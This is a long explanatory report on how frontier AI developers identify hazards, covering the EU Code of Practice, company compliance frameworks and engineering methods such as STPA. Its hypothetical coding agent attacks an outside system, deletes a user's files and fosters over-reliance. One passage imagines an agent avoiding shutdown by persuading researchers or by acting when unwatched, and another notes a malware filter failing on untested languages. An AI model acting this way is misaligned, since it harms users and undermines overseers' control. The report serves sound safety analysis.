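The developer might eventually decide that one of the four risks is acceptable for a particular model, but it still has to assess that risk. For each of the four, it also has to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. For any other systemic risk, it can use different criteria if tiers don't work well.

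Finally, the developer writes scenarios of how each identified risk might come about. The Code leaves the number of scenarios and their level of detail to the developer, as long as they are "appropriate". Later steps depend on these scenarios. When testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model, they have to be at least as skilled at this as the attackers in the relevant scenario, so a scenario about a lone novice requires less skilled testers than one about a criminal group. A developer can also skip some of the work on a new model if, among other conditions, it foresees no scenario materially different from those for a model it has already assessed.

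The developer must complete the whole process before releasing a model and repeat it when conditions change significantly. In between, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a new stage of training or a change in what the model can access.

### METR's example of the process

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for developers to adapt. The framework takes the point of view of an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the Code. METR cautions that it does not consider the framework state of the art or believe it would reduce risks to acceptable levels. The framework is best read as a sketch of what following the Code might involve.

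METR divides identification into "risk enumeration" and "risk selection". In enumeration, the imaginary developer reviews the Code's five types of risk, using outside research, its own monitoring and incident reports, and information from regulators and research institutes. In selection, it automatically includes the four required risks. It picks others by considering whether they stem from advanced capabilities, whether they could have a large impact, how fast they could develop and whether anyone could undo the damage. It also considers the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances.

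The Code covers both steps in a single measure. Separating them makes exclusions easier to see, because any risk on the first list but not the second has been excluded. In the August 2025 version, the imaginary developer also promises to state in its model cards (public reports on its models) which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one. An outsider could then check, for example, whether the developer considered harm to public mental health and why it decided not to assess it.

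However, METR's enumeration step lists only types of risk, a few examples and some places to look. It gives no method for coming up with risks, such as a workshop or one of the structured techniques that engineers use. A company that copied the text could satisfy it with anything from an afternoon's discussion to a six-month study.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also serves as the public summary of the company's framework under the Code. It describes how OpenAI identifies risks only in general terms, citing "a variety of structured processes" and a "holistic" assessment that draws on internal research and, where appropriate, on academics, other experts, industry bodies and governments. OpenAI identifies only the four risks that the Code requires. The document does not include the longer list OpenAI started from, or any risk it considered and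 rejected.

OpenAI's definitions of cyber offence and CBRN follow the Code closely, but its definition of harmful manipulation has a different emphasis. OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion or undermine democracy. The Code also covers manipulation of a few powerful people, particularly through long conversations. A model that gradually talked a finance minister into a disastrous decision would clearly fall under the Code's definition, but it fits OpenAI's examples less well.

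OpenAI's lack of tiers for manipulation is also a problem under the Code, which requires them for all four risks. The full version that goes to the AI Office may contain some. Judging by the public version, OpenAI lists manipulation but cannot yet assess it as the Code requires.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic's December 2025 announcement of the framework named cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. By July 2026, Anthropic's description of the framework also included harmful manipulation, so it listed the same four risks as OpenAI's. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reproduces the framework's changelog, in which an entry for March 2026 refers to "all four systemic risk categories" and adds early tiers for manipulation. The changelog has no entry about a fifth risk or a candidate that Anthropic rejected.

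It is hard to reconstruct how Anthropic arrived at these categories. Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier versions of the framework from the site that hosts it. Readers can see Anthropic's account of the changes but can't compare it with the old text. They can't check, for example, whether the first version left manipulation out or included it without tiers.

Anthropic also studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity, but lists this work separately from the compliance framework. These subjects clearly fall within the Code's five types of risk. Anthropic may have considered them for the framework and decided they weren't systemic, or it may have left them with the teams that already handled them. It doesn't explain which in its public summary.

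Both companies ended up with exactly the four risks they were required to include. It seems more likely that they treated the minimum as the full list than that each did a thorough analysis and found nothing else that qualified. However, both also wrote these frameworks to comply with a California law that focuses on catastrophes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a minority of safety frameworks cover other risks, such as unlawful discrimination at scale and child sexual exploitation.

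### Other ways to sort the hazards

Researchers, governments and companies have produced many other broad lists, and they divide the field quite differently.

| List | Sorts mainly by | Number of types |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Who or what could be harmed | 5, plus 4 mandatory risks |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Subject area, with a second sorting by cause | 7 domains |
| NIST generative AI profile | Kind of problem | 12 |
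| Anthropic's 2025 framework for harms | Kind of impact on people | 5 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | How the harm comes about | 4 |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Technology, use or wider effects | 3 |

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks that researchers have collected from existing lists. They sort each risk by domain, and also by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after release. The categories for cause, intent and timing help to find gaps. For instance, if a developer's risk register contained almost no risks that an AI system causes unintentionally before release, someone might ask whether it had missed risks from internal tests.

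NIST, the US standards agency, published its profile in 2024, listing 12 risks that range from CBRN information to intellectual property and environmental impact. One, which it calls "human-AI configuration", includes people relying too much on an AI system. Dependence on bad advice would therefore clearly fit on this list, whereas someone using the Code would have to work out where it belonged.

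Anthropic's 2025 framework for harms covers physical, psychological, economic and societal impacts, and effects on individual autonomy. Anthropic uses it for ordinary products as well as extreme risks. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic's New AI Harm Framework Invites Risk Nuance to Today's Models* describes one example involving models that operate other software on a user's behalf. Anthropic found that unauthorised automation on banking platforms could lead to fraud, and used the framework to work out where it needed more monitoring. A team that screened only for catastrophic risks would have had little reason to look at this.

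NVIDIA also looks beyond catastrophes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that NVIDIA and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, both emphasise risks specific to particular domains. This makes sense for companies whose customers use models for specialised tasks, since the same error could be trivial in one product and dangerous in another.

The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, divides risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. It covers every stage from identification to governance, according to AI45Lab's *Publications*, the laboratory's list of its framework documents. But when researchers put it into practice, they tested seven areas:

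- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception
- uncontrolled AI research and development
- self-replication
- collusion

These areas cover three of the four categories, but not accidents. A coding agent that deletes files would fit the framework well, but that round of testing would not have covered it.

The Chinese government's framework groups risks by whether they come from the technology itself, its applications or its wider effects. It also has a dedicated part on agents, as *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes.

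You can tell little about how complete a list is from the number of types it contains. NIST has 12 types and the Shanghai framework has four, but "accidents" alone could include several of NIST's. A developer choosing between these lists would do better to consider what each makes easy to overlook. A list sorted by cause encourages people to think about attackers and malfunctions, but they may forget a group of victims. If the list is sorted by who gets hurt, they may think about patients, voters and children without noticing that a model has permissions it doesn't need.

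### The case for screening everything together

If a developer lists a hazard before dropping it, other people can question the decision. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might pose a risk, but left them out because the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in the current commitments" (quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification*, 2025). Anyone who disagreed knew what evidence to bring, and Anthropic could revisit the question once the research improved. Less than a year later, Anthropic had tiers for manipulation in its compliance framework. The published reason may have had nothing to do with this, since the Code had by then made it mandatory to address manipulation, but readers could compare the new position with the old one.

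In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also recorded some risks that it had not fully adopted, placing long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks in "Research Categories" for further work. By contrast, Google DeepMind attributed its choice of domains to "early research". The Future of Life Institute found no formal method behind the choice in Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, so someone who thinks the company missed a domain has no reasoning to dispute.

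None of these three frameworks was a broad screen, and a specialist team can also record the hazards it excludes. The advantage of a broad screen is that the whole company has one list, so if the screen was done properly, nobody has considered a hazard that is missing from it. When each team keeps its own register, a hazard missing from the misuse team's may be in another team's.

Under the Code, developers must record the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. This lets the regulator challenge a decision to exclude a hazard even if the public never hears of it, but the office needs enough staff to do so. When the European Commission's chairs and vice-chairs for the chapter finished it, they warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. They recommended a dedicated team for this and a safety unit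 of 100 people.

Developers also need to record changes to the list after they publish it. Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions of safety frameworks. Where developers had published some account of their changes, it failed to fully identify 64% of the material ones. For changes to the scope of evaluation, which include what a developer will and won't assess, the figure was 46%. In one case, Meta replaced a file without changing the version number, and the new text covered only models that exceeded the most advanced ones, no longer those that matched them. An AI system did the first round of coding and no other person coded the data independently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Still, they suggest that developers often change their exclusions without telling readers. The Code requires a changelog that explains how and why a framework has changed. Zhu argues that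 rules should also require developers to list each change, because a general explanation can leave many of them out.

The other strong argument for a broad screen is that it makes shared causes easier to see. In the coding-agent example, a reliability engineer might fix the deleted files by adding a confirmation prompt, while a security specialist might deal with the attack on an outside system by blocking some websites. Someone looking at both hazards would be more likely to notice that the agent keeps doing things nobody authorised. A change to its training or permissions might then reduce both.

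The Code encourages a broad screen because developers use the same lists of sources for every type of risk. If access to tools is listed next to six different risks, it's an obvious place to start. Developers also have to decide whether each risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* likewise recommends paying attention to how risks interact and combine, alongside measures for particular situations.

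Anthropic found one such shared cause when it used its harm framework to study how models respond to requests. Enterprise AI World reports that models trained to be more helpful can also lean towards harmful behaviour, such as sharing sensitive information. A privacy team could try to fix the information sharing by itself, but the cause is a training decision that affects many other hazards.

### Does a long list create false confidence?

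One objection to a taxonomy is that people treat it as complete. A team that has put something under every heading feels finished, and a hazard that fits none of the headings becomes harder to notice than it would be without a list. The Code's drafters tried to prevent this by making the lists of sources non-exhaustive and requiring some open-ended testing, but telling a team that a list is incomplete does not help it find what is missing.

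The compliance frameworks give this objection some support. The Code lists four risks that developers must always include and sets out a broad process for finding others, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names a fifth. The four specific risks seem to have influenced what the companies published more than the five general types did.

Like longer lists, the five types also have the weakness that a broad heading can include an unusual hazard without prompting anyone to think of it. Almost any harm could count as a risk to "society as a whole", so a developer will always find something to put under that heading. It could put election interference there, consider the heading covered and never think about programmers losing the habit of checking code.

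Removing the taxonomy would not solve this. A specialist team also has a list, usually a shorter one, and can just as easily mistake it for a complete one. Developers were not doing well at risk identification before the compliance frameworks appeared. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the median developer scored 16% on risk identification, and a developer that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached only 47%. Given these low scores, a list that prompts people to consider public health or fundamental rights is likely to help more than it misleads.

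Developers can also reduce the false confidence by checking one list against another. For example, the coding agent's reviewers could write down everything they can think of under the Code's five types of harm, then check whether their notes cover each of the 37 sources. If nobody has mentioned the level of human oversight, they have found a specific gap to discuss. This won't reveal a hazard that both lists miss, and it leaves less time to study each hazard in depth. But it's a better test of the list than checking whether every heading has something under it.

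### The coding agent under the Code

Suppose the developer of the coding agent has signed the Code, and one group works through all five hazards.

Malware is included automatically because it falls under cyber offence. The group might write a scenario in which a small criminal gang uses the agent to adapt ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay) to attack hundreds of hospitals at once. A single user getting help with a simple virus would probably not count as a systemic risk, but tests based on the hospital scenario would also reveal a good deal about that case.

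The Code does not list stolen weights as a risk in themselves, but it does list vulnerability to theft and weak infrastructure security as sources of risk. The group would therefore add theft to its other scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, for example, the gang might be running a stolen copy of the model. People writing about malware would then have to think about security, which they might not do if another team handled it. The Code also has separate security requirements, but they don't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

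For the attack on an outside system, the group could start from loss of control, since the agent is doing something its developers didn't direct. The sources of this risk include acting without reasonable regard for the law, operating autonomously and having access to tools. Cyber offence also looks relevant, though the Code's description of it mostly concerns models that help malicious actors. The group doesn't have to choose between the two categories, as long as it writes a scenario in which the agent attacks someone during a test.

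The full assessment is due before release, but the attack happens weeks earlier, during internal testing, so a developer that waited until just before release would write the scenario too late. In the November 2025 version of METR's example, the imaginary developer begins identifying risks when training starts and runs lighter tests before giving the model new tools. A developer that followed this would have to stop and test the agent before switching on web access. OpenAI's public framework is less clear on this point. It applies to models used inside the company only in some cases, for risks that involve circumventing oversight.

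The deleted files are harder to classify. One lost folder is not a systemic risk. But the sources of risk include the number of users and how easily a model can operate at scale, so the group has to consider an update that makes the agent delete files at thousands of companies on the same day. That could be a risk to economic security, or to public health if hospitals use the agent.

Someone might object that even a weak agent can delete files, so the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. The group could reply that no hospital would trust a weak agent with its records. This reply seems convincing, since people grant the permissions because the agent is more capable. But another group could reasonably decide that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, and would need to write down why.

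Dependence on bad advice would fit under society as a whole, or under economic security if many companies came to rely on unchecked code. Several of the sources apply, including hallucination, the number of users and low human oversight. It isn't harmful manipulation, because nobody is trying to distort what users believe. Under the Code's characteristics, its slow development counts against treating it as a systemic risk, but it grows with the number of users and could be hard to reverse if programmers lose the ability to check the agent's work. The user surveys that the Code suggests are one of the few ways to detect it.

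The group therefore has a decent argument for assessing this hazard. If it followed what OpenAI and Anthropic have published, though, it would probably assess only the four required risks. In that case, it would be most useful to write an entry such as: "Set aside because most users in our survey still test the agent's code before running it. Reconsider if fewer than half do." Anyone who repeated the survey a year later would know whether to reopen the question.

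## Analysing the whole system instead of starting from a list

Separate assessments and broad screens both start from a list of severe risks, kinds of harm or sources of risk. Many safety engineers would instead start with the system, meaning the people, software and procedures that do a job together. They would describe how it works and then ask how it could reach a dangerous state.

Their main reason is that accidents can happen when nothing breaks. The engineer Nancy Leveson built an accident model called STAMP around this idea. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains her insight that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component.

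*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) repeats an example from aviation. While an aircraft's anti-skid system is operating, wheel-speed signals can briefly drop to zero. Two controllers that rely on those signals may then both have an incorrect model of what is happening. As a result, the aircraft could brake too little on landing, even though each part worked as designed.

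Something similar could happen with the coding agent. Suppose it asks the user's permission before every deletion, as its designers intended. The user reads the first 20 requests, finds them all harmless and starts approving the rest without reading them. Later, the user tells the agent to clear out old test data. The agent finds a folder that looks like old test data but holds a week of the user's work, asks permission to delete it, gets approval and deletes it. An investigator looking for a failed part would struggle to find one. The user stopped reading the requests because there were too many, so adding more wouldn't help.

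### Five established techniques

Ziosi and colleagues describe five structured techniques for finding hazards and their causes. The techniques differ mainly in what people examine and what they ask about it. A developer could try all five on the coding agent.

HAZID, short for hazard identification, is a structured brainstorm about a whole project, usually held near its start. For each hazard the group identifies, it discusses what could cause it, what would follow, and which controls exist or might help. A group planning the coding agent might notice that its web access could let it reach computers the company doesn't own. The agent might do this if it couldn't finish a test task on its own machine, and blocking outgoing connections would be an obvious control.

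In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, the group writes down what the designers intended at each step of a process, then applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to find ways the step could go differently. For example, at the step where the agent asks permission to delete something, "no" could mean that the agent deletes without asking. "Less" could mean that the request names a folder but doesn't say what is in it. "More" could mean that the agent makes so many requests that the user stops reading them, which is how the user lost the folder.

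The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) uses looser prompts. The group considers a system or procedure as a whole and combines words such as "timing" and "amount" with questions that begin "what if". For "timing", the group might ask, "What if customers leave the agent running overnight, when nobody can answer its questions?" For "amount", it might ask, "What if one customer runs 1,000 copies at once?"

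In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts divide the system into elements and ask how each could fail, why, with what effect, and which controls would help. One element of the coding agent might be a filter that blocks requests for malware. It could fail on requests in a language that its designers rarely tested, and a customer would then get working malware. One control would be to check the agent's answers as well as the requests.

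Fishbone analysis works backward from an event. Analysts write the event at the head of a fish-shaped diagram and draw a bone for each category of cause, such as people, equipment or management. They then keep asking "why?" along each bone until the answers stop being useful. Koessler and Schuett suggest using it before testing an agent, where the event is the agent avoiding shutdown. One bone could be the researchers, whom the agent might persuade to leave it on. Another could be the test procedure, whose questions might reveal when nobody is watching, such as during a change of shift.

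FMEA would probably miss the lost folder because no element failed. Fishbone analysis could explain the loss, but only after someone had thought of it or found it on a list, and written it at the head of the diagram. Koessler and Schuett also warn that fishbone analysis follows causes in a straight line and can't represent feedback loops, such as two companies that each cut corners because the other does.

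### How STPA works

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from her accident model. STPA treats safety as a matter of control. Someone or something has to keep the system out of dangerous states, and analysts look for ways that control could be missing or wrong. Engineers already use STPA widely in aviation, rail and the car industry.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out four stages. For example, a developer could apply them to its own process for releasing a model.

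**Stage 1: losses and hazards.** The analysts first agree on the losses, which are outcomes that the people involved find unacceptable. This developer chooses two: people outside the company suffer serious harm, and customers lose data or money. The analysts then define the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. A criminal who wants malware isn't a hazard in this sense, but a released model that will write it for him is. The analysts settle on three:

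- **H1:** Customers can use a model whose safeguards are too weak for what it can do.
- **H2:** The model has tools or permissions that nobody has assessed.
- **H3:** A model stays in use after it has started causing harm.

Reversing a hazard gives a constraint that the system must satisfy. Reversing H2, for instance, gives the rule that the model must never have an unassessed tool. The three hazards are still a list, but it is short and general, and the later stages add the detail.

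**Stage 2: the control structure.** The analysts now draw a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. It takes control actions, such as giving an order or changing a setting, and gets feedback about the results. A simple version for this developer would contain the following:

| Controller | Control actions | What it controls | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
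| Company leaders | Approve a release; withdraw a model | Engineers | Safety group's recommendation; incident reports |
| Safety group | Orders tests | Testing team | Test results |
| Engineers | Give the model tools; switch on filters | The model | Records of what the model does |
| Monitoring staff | Suspend accounts | Customers' access | Conversations that a filter has flagged |

Analysts can begin with whole teams and add individual people and programs later. Even this rough analysis shows that the safety group gets test results, but nobody tells it when engineers give the model a new tool.

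**Stage 3: unsafe control actions.** The analysts take each control action and ask whether it could lead to a hazard in four situations: nobody takes it; somebody takes it when it is unsafe; it comes too early, too late or out of order; or it stops too soon or lasts too long. They assume the worst about outside conditions. They don't yet ask why the action would happen or whether an existing safeguard would stop the harm. Four of the control actions give these results:

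| Control action | Not taken | Taken, but unsafe | Wrong time or order | Too short or too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety group orders tests | Nobody tests a model that engineers call a minor update (H1) | Testers study a version without the tools customers will get (H2) | Testers finish before the last round of training (H1) | Testers stop at a deadline while the model's scores are still rising with extra attempts (H1) |
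| Leaders approve a release | Customers keep using an older model with known faults (H3) | Leaders approve a model although its filters failed their tests (H1) | Leaders approve before the safety group makes its recommendation (H1) | The approval still stands after engineers retrain the model (H1) |
| Engineers give the model a tool | No hazard found | Engineers add web access that nobody has assessed (H2) | Engineers add a tool and ask for an assessment afterwards (H2) | Engineers leave a tool on after the trial it was meant for (H2) |
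| Leaders withdraw a model | A harmful model stays available (H3) | Customers switch to an older model with weaker filters (H1) | Leaders debate for a week while the harm continues (H3) | Leaders restore the model before anyone fixes the fault (H3) |

Working through the four questions mechanically is useful because it makes people consider cases that seem safe. If a new model fixes a dangerous fault in the old one, leaders who refuse to approve it leave customers with the fault, but few people at a release meeting would worry about a refusal. Withdrawing a model can also be unsafe, depending on what its customers use instead.

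**Stage 4: loss scenarios.** Finally, the analysts explain why an unsafe control action might happen, or why a correct one might have no effect. The cause may be a software bug, a bad instruction, or a mistake in the controller's process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls.

For example, engineers might add web access that nobody has assessed after the safety group tested the model without it and approved the model "for use as a coding agent". The engineers reasonably think this approval covers any tool that coding agents normally have. On the company's change form, they have to say whether the model itself has changed. It hasn't, so they answer no, and the form never reaches the safety group even though everyone has followed the rules. To prevent this, the developer could list the approved tools in each approval and send every change of tools to the safety group. In some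 versions of the method, such as the one in *RL-STPA* (2026), writing these requirements is a fifth step.

In another scenario, leaders rightly order the model withdrawn, but the withdrawal is incomplete. Engineers confirm that the model is off, which is true of the company's own service, but a cloud provider still offers a copy. The leaders believe the danger is over because their feedback covers only part of what they are trying to control. A useful requirement would be to check every place where customers can reach the model.

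Each scenario leads back to an unsafe control action, a hazard and a loss. If the developer later adds a second cloud provider, staff can look up which scenarios the change affects. They can also limit the work by choosing one loss and examining only the control actions that could cause it, though they still need the full diagram.

### The coding agent as a control problem

STPA may be most useful for finding cases where people depend on bad advice, which are hard to find by testing a model alone. For example, a programmer who reviews an AI agent's code is a controller, and each review is a control action. The analysts would ask what happens if the programmer skips the review, approves faulty code, reviews the code only after it is running, or stops reviewing after the agent has done well for a month.

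Feedback makes this problem worse. Code that runs without an error looks correct, so the programmer trusts the agent more while its hidden mistakes build up. Better feedback might help, for example if the developer showed programmers some faults in work they had recently approved.

For the attack on an outside system, the analysts would ask who can cut off web access during a test and how that person would know to do it. If nobody in the diagram has that job, the analysts can see the gap before the test begins. The diagram would also show the permission requests that led to the lost folder, with the user as the controller.

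STPA adds less for malware, because threat modelling already covers in detail what an attacker needs. STPA would mainly check whether filters and staff respond properly. Analysts would identify the theft of model weights only if they included the company's computer security in the system, rather than just the agent and its users.

### What STPA adds, and what it costs

Mylius tried STPA on one published scenario about an AI agent working inside a company. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for this scenario. Using STPA, Mylius identified technical, human, organisational and operational causes of harm, and addressing them would have strengthened the safety case. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

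The study supports only a modest version of this claim. The safety case was not meant to be exhaustive, so an analysis could find more causes without being very good. The study had no comparison group that brainstormed about the same scenario for the same number of hours. Mylius traced only four unsafe control actions to their causes and chose them to show variety. The scenario was also hypothetical, so there were no staff who could correct the diagram. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might reach similar results.

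Still, STPA would plausibly lead people to organisational causes. Its diagram includes teams and managers as well as software, so analysts have to ask about their decisions too. According to Koessler and Schuett, the inventors of STPA claim that it finds more causes than other techniques, but it may just find different ones. They recommend using it alongside other methods, which seems sensible until trials on AI systems show how the methods compare.

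Cost is probably a bigger obstacle than doubts about the method's value. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* calls cost the binding constraint on efforts to spread this kind of analysis. In response, Mylius cites a pilot study at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects that Google could probably have used to prevent at least four major incidents, had it known of them from the start. This judgment relies on hindsight, and Google's engineers understood their service better than anyone understands a new model. But five months of part-time work by two people costs little compared with testing a frontier model.

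AI could further reduce the effort involved. STPA divides the work into small, well-defined tasks, and Mylius thinks language models could do some of them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such a tool and finds hazards in it. For example, the tool could email a report before errors were resolved, or someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of a system. A developer that used a language model this way would need to check the model's work, particularly if the model was helping to analyse its own release.

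### Starting from the model's own characteristics

STPA examines who controls the model, but it helps analysts less in working out what the model could do with its abilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this called aspect-oriented hazard analysis. It is the first part of a larger framework, in which assessors then estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands.

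An aspect is a characteristic of the AI system or its surroundings. The method has four categories of aspect. Two are capabilities and affordances, which mean much the same as before. The other two are domain knowledge, which is the system's information about subjects such as software flaws or human psychology, and impact domains, which are what the system could harm, such as individuals, society or the biosphere.

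Assessors work through five levels, from these categories to groups of aspects, single aspects, clusters of hazards and individual hazards. For example, they might go from domain knowledge to psychology and then to the hazard of an AI system writing deceptive emails aimed at particular victims. The researchers supply the upper levels and some sample hazards, and assessors add others that suit their system. They can draw these from catalogues of attacks, incident databases, experts and language models.

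Assessors then examine the aspects in three ways. In bottleneck analysis, they imagine one aspect at a time at the highest level plausible for this system, while everything else stays the same, to learn which increases would create a new kind of danger. For the coding agent, they might hold its skills fixed and raise its access from one folder to a company's whole network. An agent that could damage only one project could then disrupt the company. If they instead hold its access fixed and raise its knowledge of software flaws, they might find that it could break out even with access to only one folder.

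In competence-incompetence analysis, assessors separate harm the system causes by doing something well, as when a coding agent writes excellent malware, from harm it causes by doing something badly, as when the agent deletes the wrong folder. The two can combine, for example when an agent carries out a complicated plan perfectly without understanding its side effects. Wisakanto and colleagues think hazards from competence need particular attention, both because they expect these hazards to cause greater harm and because ordinary tests mostly look for failures.

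The remaining technique, aspect interaction analysis, means studying how one aspect can amplify the risk from another. It is an important addition because bottleneck analysis holds everything else constant and so can miss these interactions. Knowledge of software flaws and wider network access might each look manageable, but an agent with both could be much more dangerous.

This method also starts from a list, but the list covers the system's characteristics and surroundings rather than a small set of disasters. The researchers choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is reasonable for a first look at a new model, when nobody knows which questions are right. But assessors still have to judge how far each aspect could plausibly go. If they underestimate the agent's knowledge of software flaws, their analysis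 will contain the same mistake, however well organised it is.

### From Codex to today's frameworks

OpenAI was doing hazard analysis of this general kind several years ago. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a model that wrote code, and summarised the hazards of using it. The researchers hoped to encourage a norm of detailed impact analysis in major machine learning research. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) then explained the method.

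They began by testing what Codex could do, although an engineer would usually expect to know this before assessing a system's hazards. Codex could handle two or three related variables in a short program but struggled with four or more, and it couldn't design a large system. The team then looked for hazards from six sources:

- the model's applications
- its alignment with what users intended
- its design and implementation
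- law and regulation
- defence and security
- economic and environmental effects

The team rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The two ratings together determined who had to act. One hazard in a published sample was that Codex would continue faulty code with more faults, which could leave other people's software insecure. The team rated this 2B, which was "unacceptable" under its rules. It expected security tools, extra training and better documentation to reduce the rating to 2C, which was still "undesirable" and needed a decision from upper management.

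Another entry covered the risk that people would use Codex to help build weapons or aerospace systems. The team rated this 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could manage only narrow tasks. It also warned that the risk might grow as the model improved. That rating can't be reused for a coding agent in 2026, but because the team gave its reason, a reader can see that the assumption about narrow tasks no longer holds.

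The team also identified dependence on bad advice as a hazard. It worried that developers would trust Codex too much and miss details they would have noticed when working by hand, which it called "falling asleep at the wheel". Separate assessments mostly miss this hazard in the coding-agent example, but OpenAI's own staff had described it years earlier, when they considered how people would use the product as well as what the model could do.

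Koessler and Schuett then looked for techniques that AI companies could borrow. They started from an international standard and the practices of finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, found more than 100 techniques and selected ten. They recommended fishbone analysis because it is simple and quick to try. They recommended STPA less strongly, mainly because it is complicated and takes time to learn. Companies could begin with bow tie analysis, a simpler method that uses a diagram to place an event between its causes and consequences and show the controls on each side. They could then use STPA for the most complex problems.

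Koessler and Schuett left out many techniques for hardware reliability because they thought broken hardware mattered much less for catastrophic AI risks. They also left out techniques for making sure people do routine tasks reliably, because AI companies seemed to have no routine tasks in which a mistake could cause a catastrophe. They said companies should reconsider these techniques if employees began overseeing dangerous systems. This seems to have happened, since OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and now has to watch for misuse of the model.

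The norm that OpenAI's researchers hoped for has developed slowly. In September 2025, Mylius found that frontier AI companies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts in their safety frameworks but described no systematic method for finding hazards. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that published risk scenarios tended to cover one domain, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and usually left out part of the path from hazard to harm. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still described the use of established hazard analysis techniques for frontier AI as limited.

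It isn't clear whether any developer now publishes a full system analysis of a current model. The "structured processes" in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework could be a formal method such as STPA or just organised meetings. Companies may do this analysis privately, and some would have good reasons not to publish a diagram of their weakest controls. They could at least name the method they use, as Mylius recommends, so that outsiders would know how they looked for hazards.

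### Can anyone draw a boundary around a general-purpose model?

Most of these methods come from industries where engineers know what they are building and what it is for. Ziosi and colleagues argue that the methods are harder to apply to frontier AI because it is complex, has many uses and interacts unpredictably with its surroundings.

HAZOP needs a clear intention for each step. A developer can state one for a permission request, but can hardly do so for a model that people use for poetry, tax returns and medical questions. FMEA needs a system that can be divided into separate parts. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can do the same for a modern neural network. An AI system may also develop new ways to fail, like a control system that can rewrite its own logic.

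STPA requires analysts to set a boundary around the system, which may be hard because customers retrain models for their own purposes and build them into products alongside software from other companies. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no standard way to list who depends on whom or who is responsible at each connection. A hazard can therefore arise where two products connect, outside the boundary that either company drew.

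The best reply is to analyse the system around the model, which includes filters, identity checks, monitoring and incident procedures. Mylius notes that interactions between these can cause harm that nobody would notice by studying each one alone. A release process has a clear purpose even if the model doesn't, and the developer knows who takes part in it. The Codex team also made its task manageable by focusing on one service that gave customers access to the model.

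Analysts don't need to understand everything inside the model either. *RL-STPA* acknowledges that STPA's steps fit engineered components and need to be reinterpreted for a system that learned its behaviour through training. But STPA also considers the worst case, so analysts can treat the coding agent as a controller that might take any action its permissions allow, then ask what would happen if it did. For example, they can tell that an agent with permission to delete a customer's backups is dangerous without knowing how likely it is to delete them.

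This reply is convincing for hazards that pass through something the developer controls, such as tests, permissions and releases. It is weaker for harm that spreads through society, such as AI concentrating power in a few companies, because the developer controls only a small part of the system and would have to guess at the rest. It is also weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download. After release, the developer can't suspend an account or withdraw the model, so most of the control structure disappears.

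Analysts also need a fairly good idea of what the model can do. If they believe an agent can't leave its test machine, they won't draw a line from that machine to the internet, and none of the four questions will lead them to consider one. The Codex team reduced this problem by testing the model first, but the team could account only for the abilities its tests had revealed.

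## Finding hazards by open-ended testing and monitoring

Testing Codex before analysing its hazards helped OpenAI's team, but somebody still had to think of each test. Some researchers conclude that no method of listing hazards will find them all, so developers have to find the rest by watching what models do. The main reason, according to Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), is that people write the tests, so the tests cover only risks that people have already imagined and learned to measure. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier model's capabilities also depend on how people prompt it and which tools and software they connect it to, and no team could try every combination.

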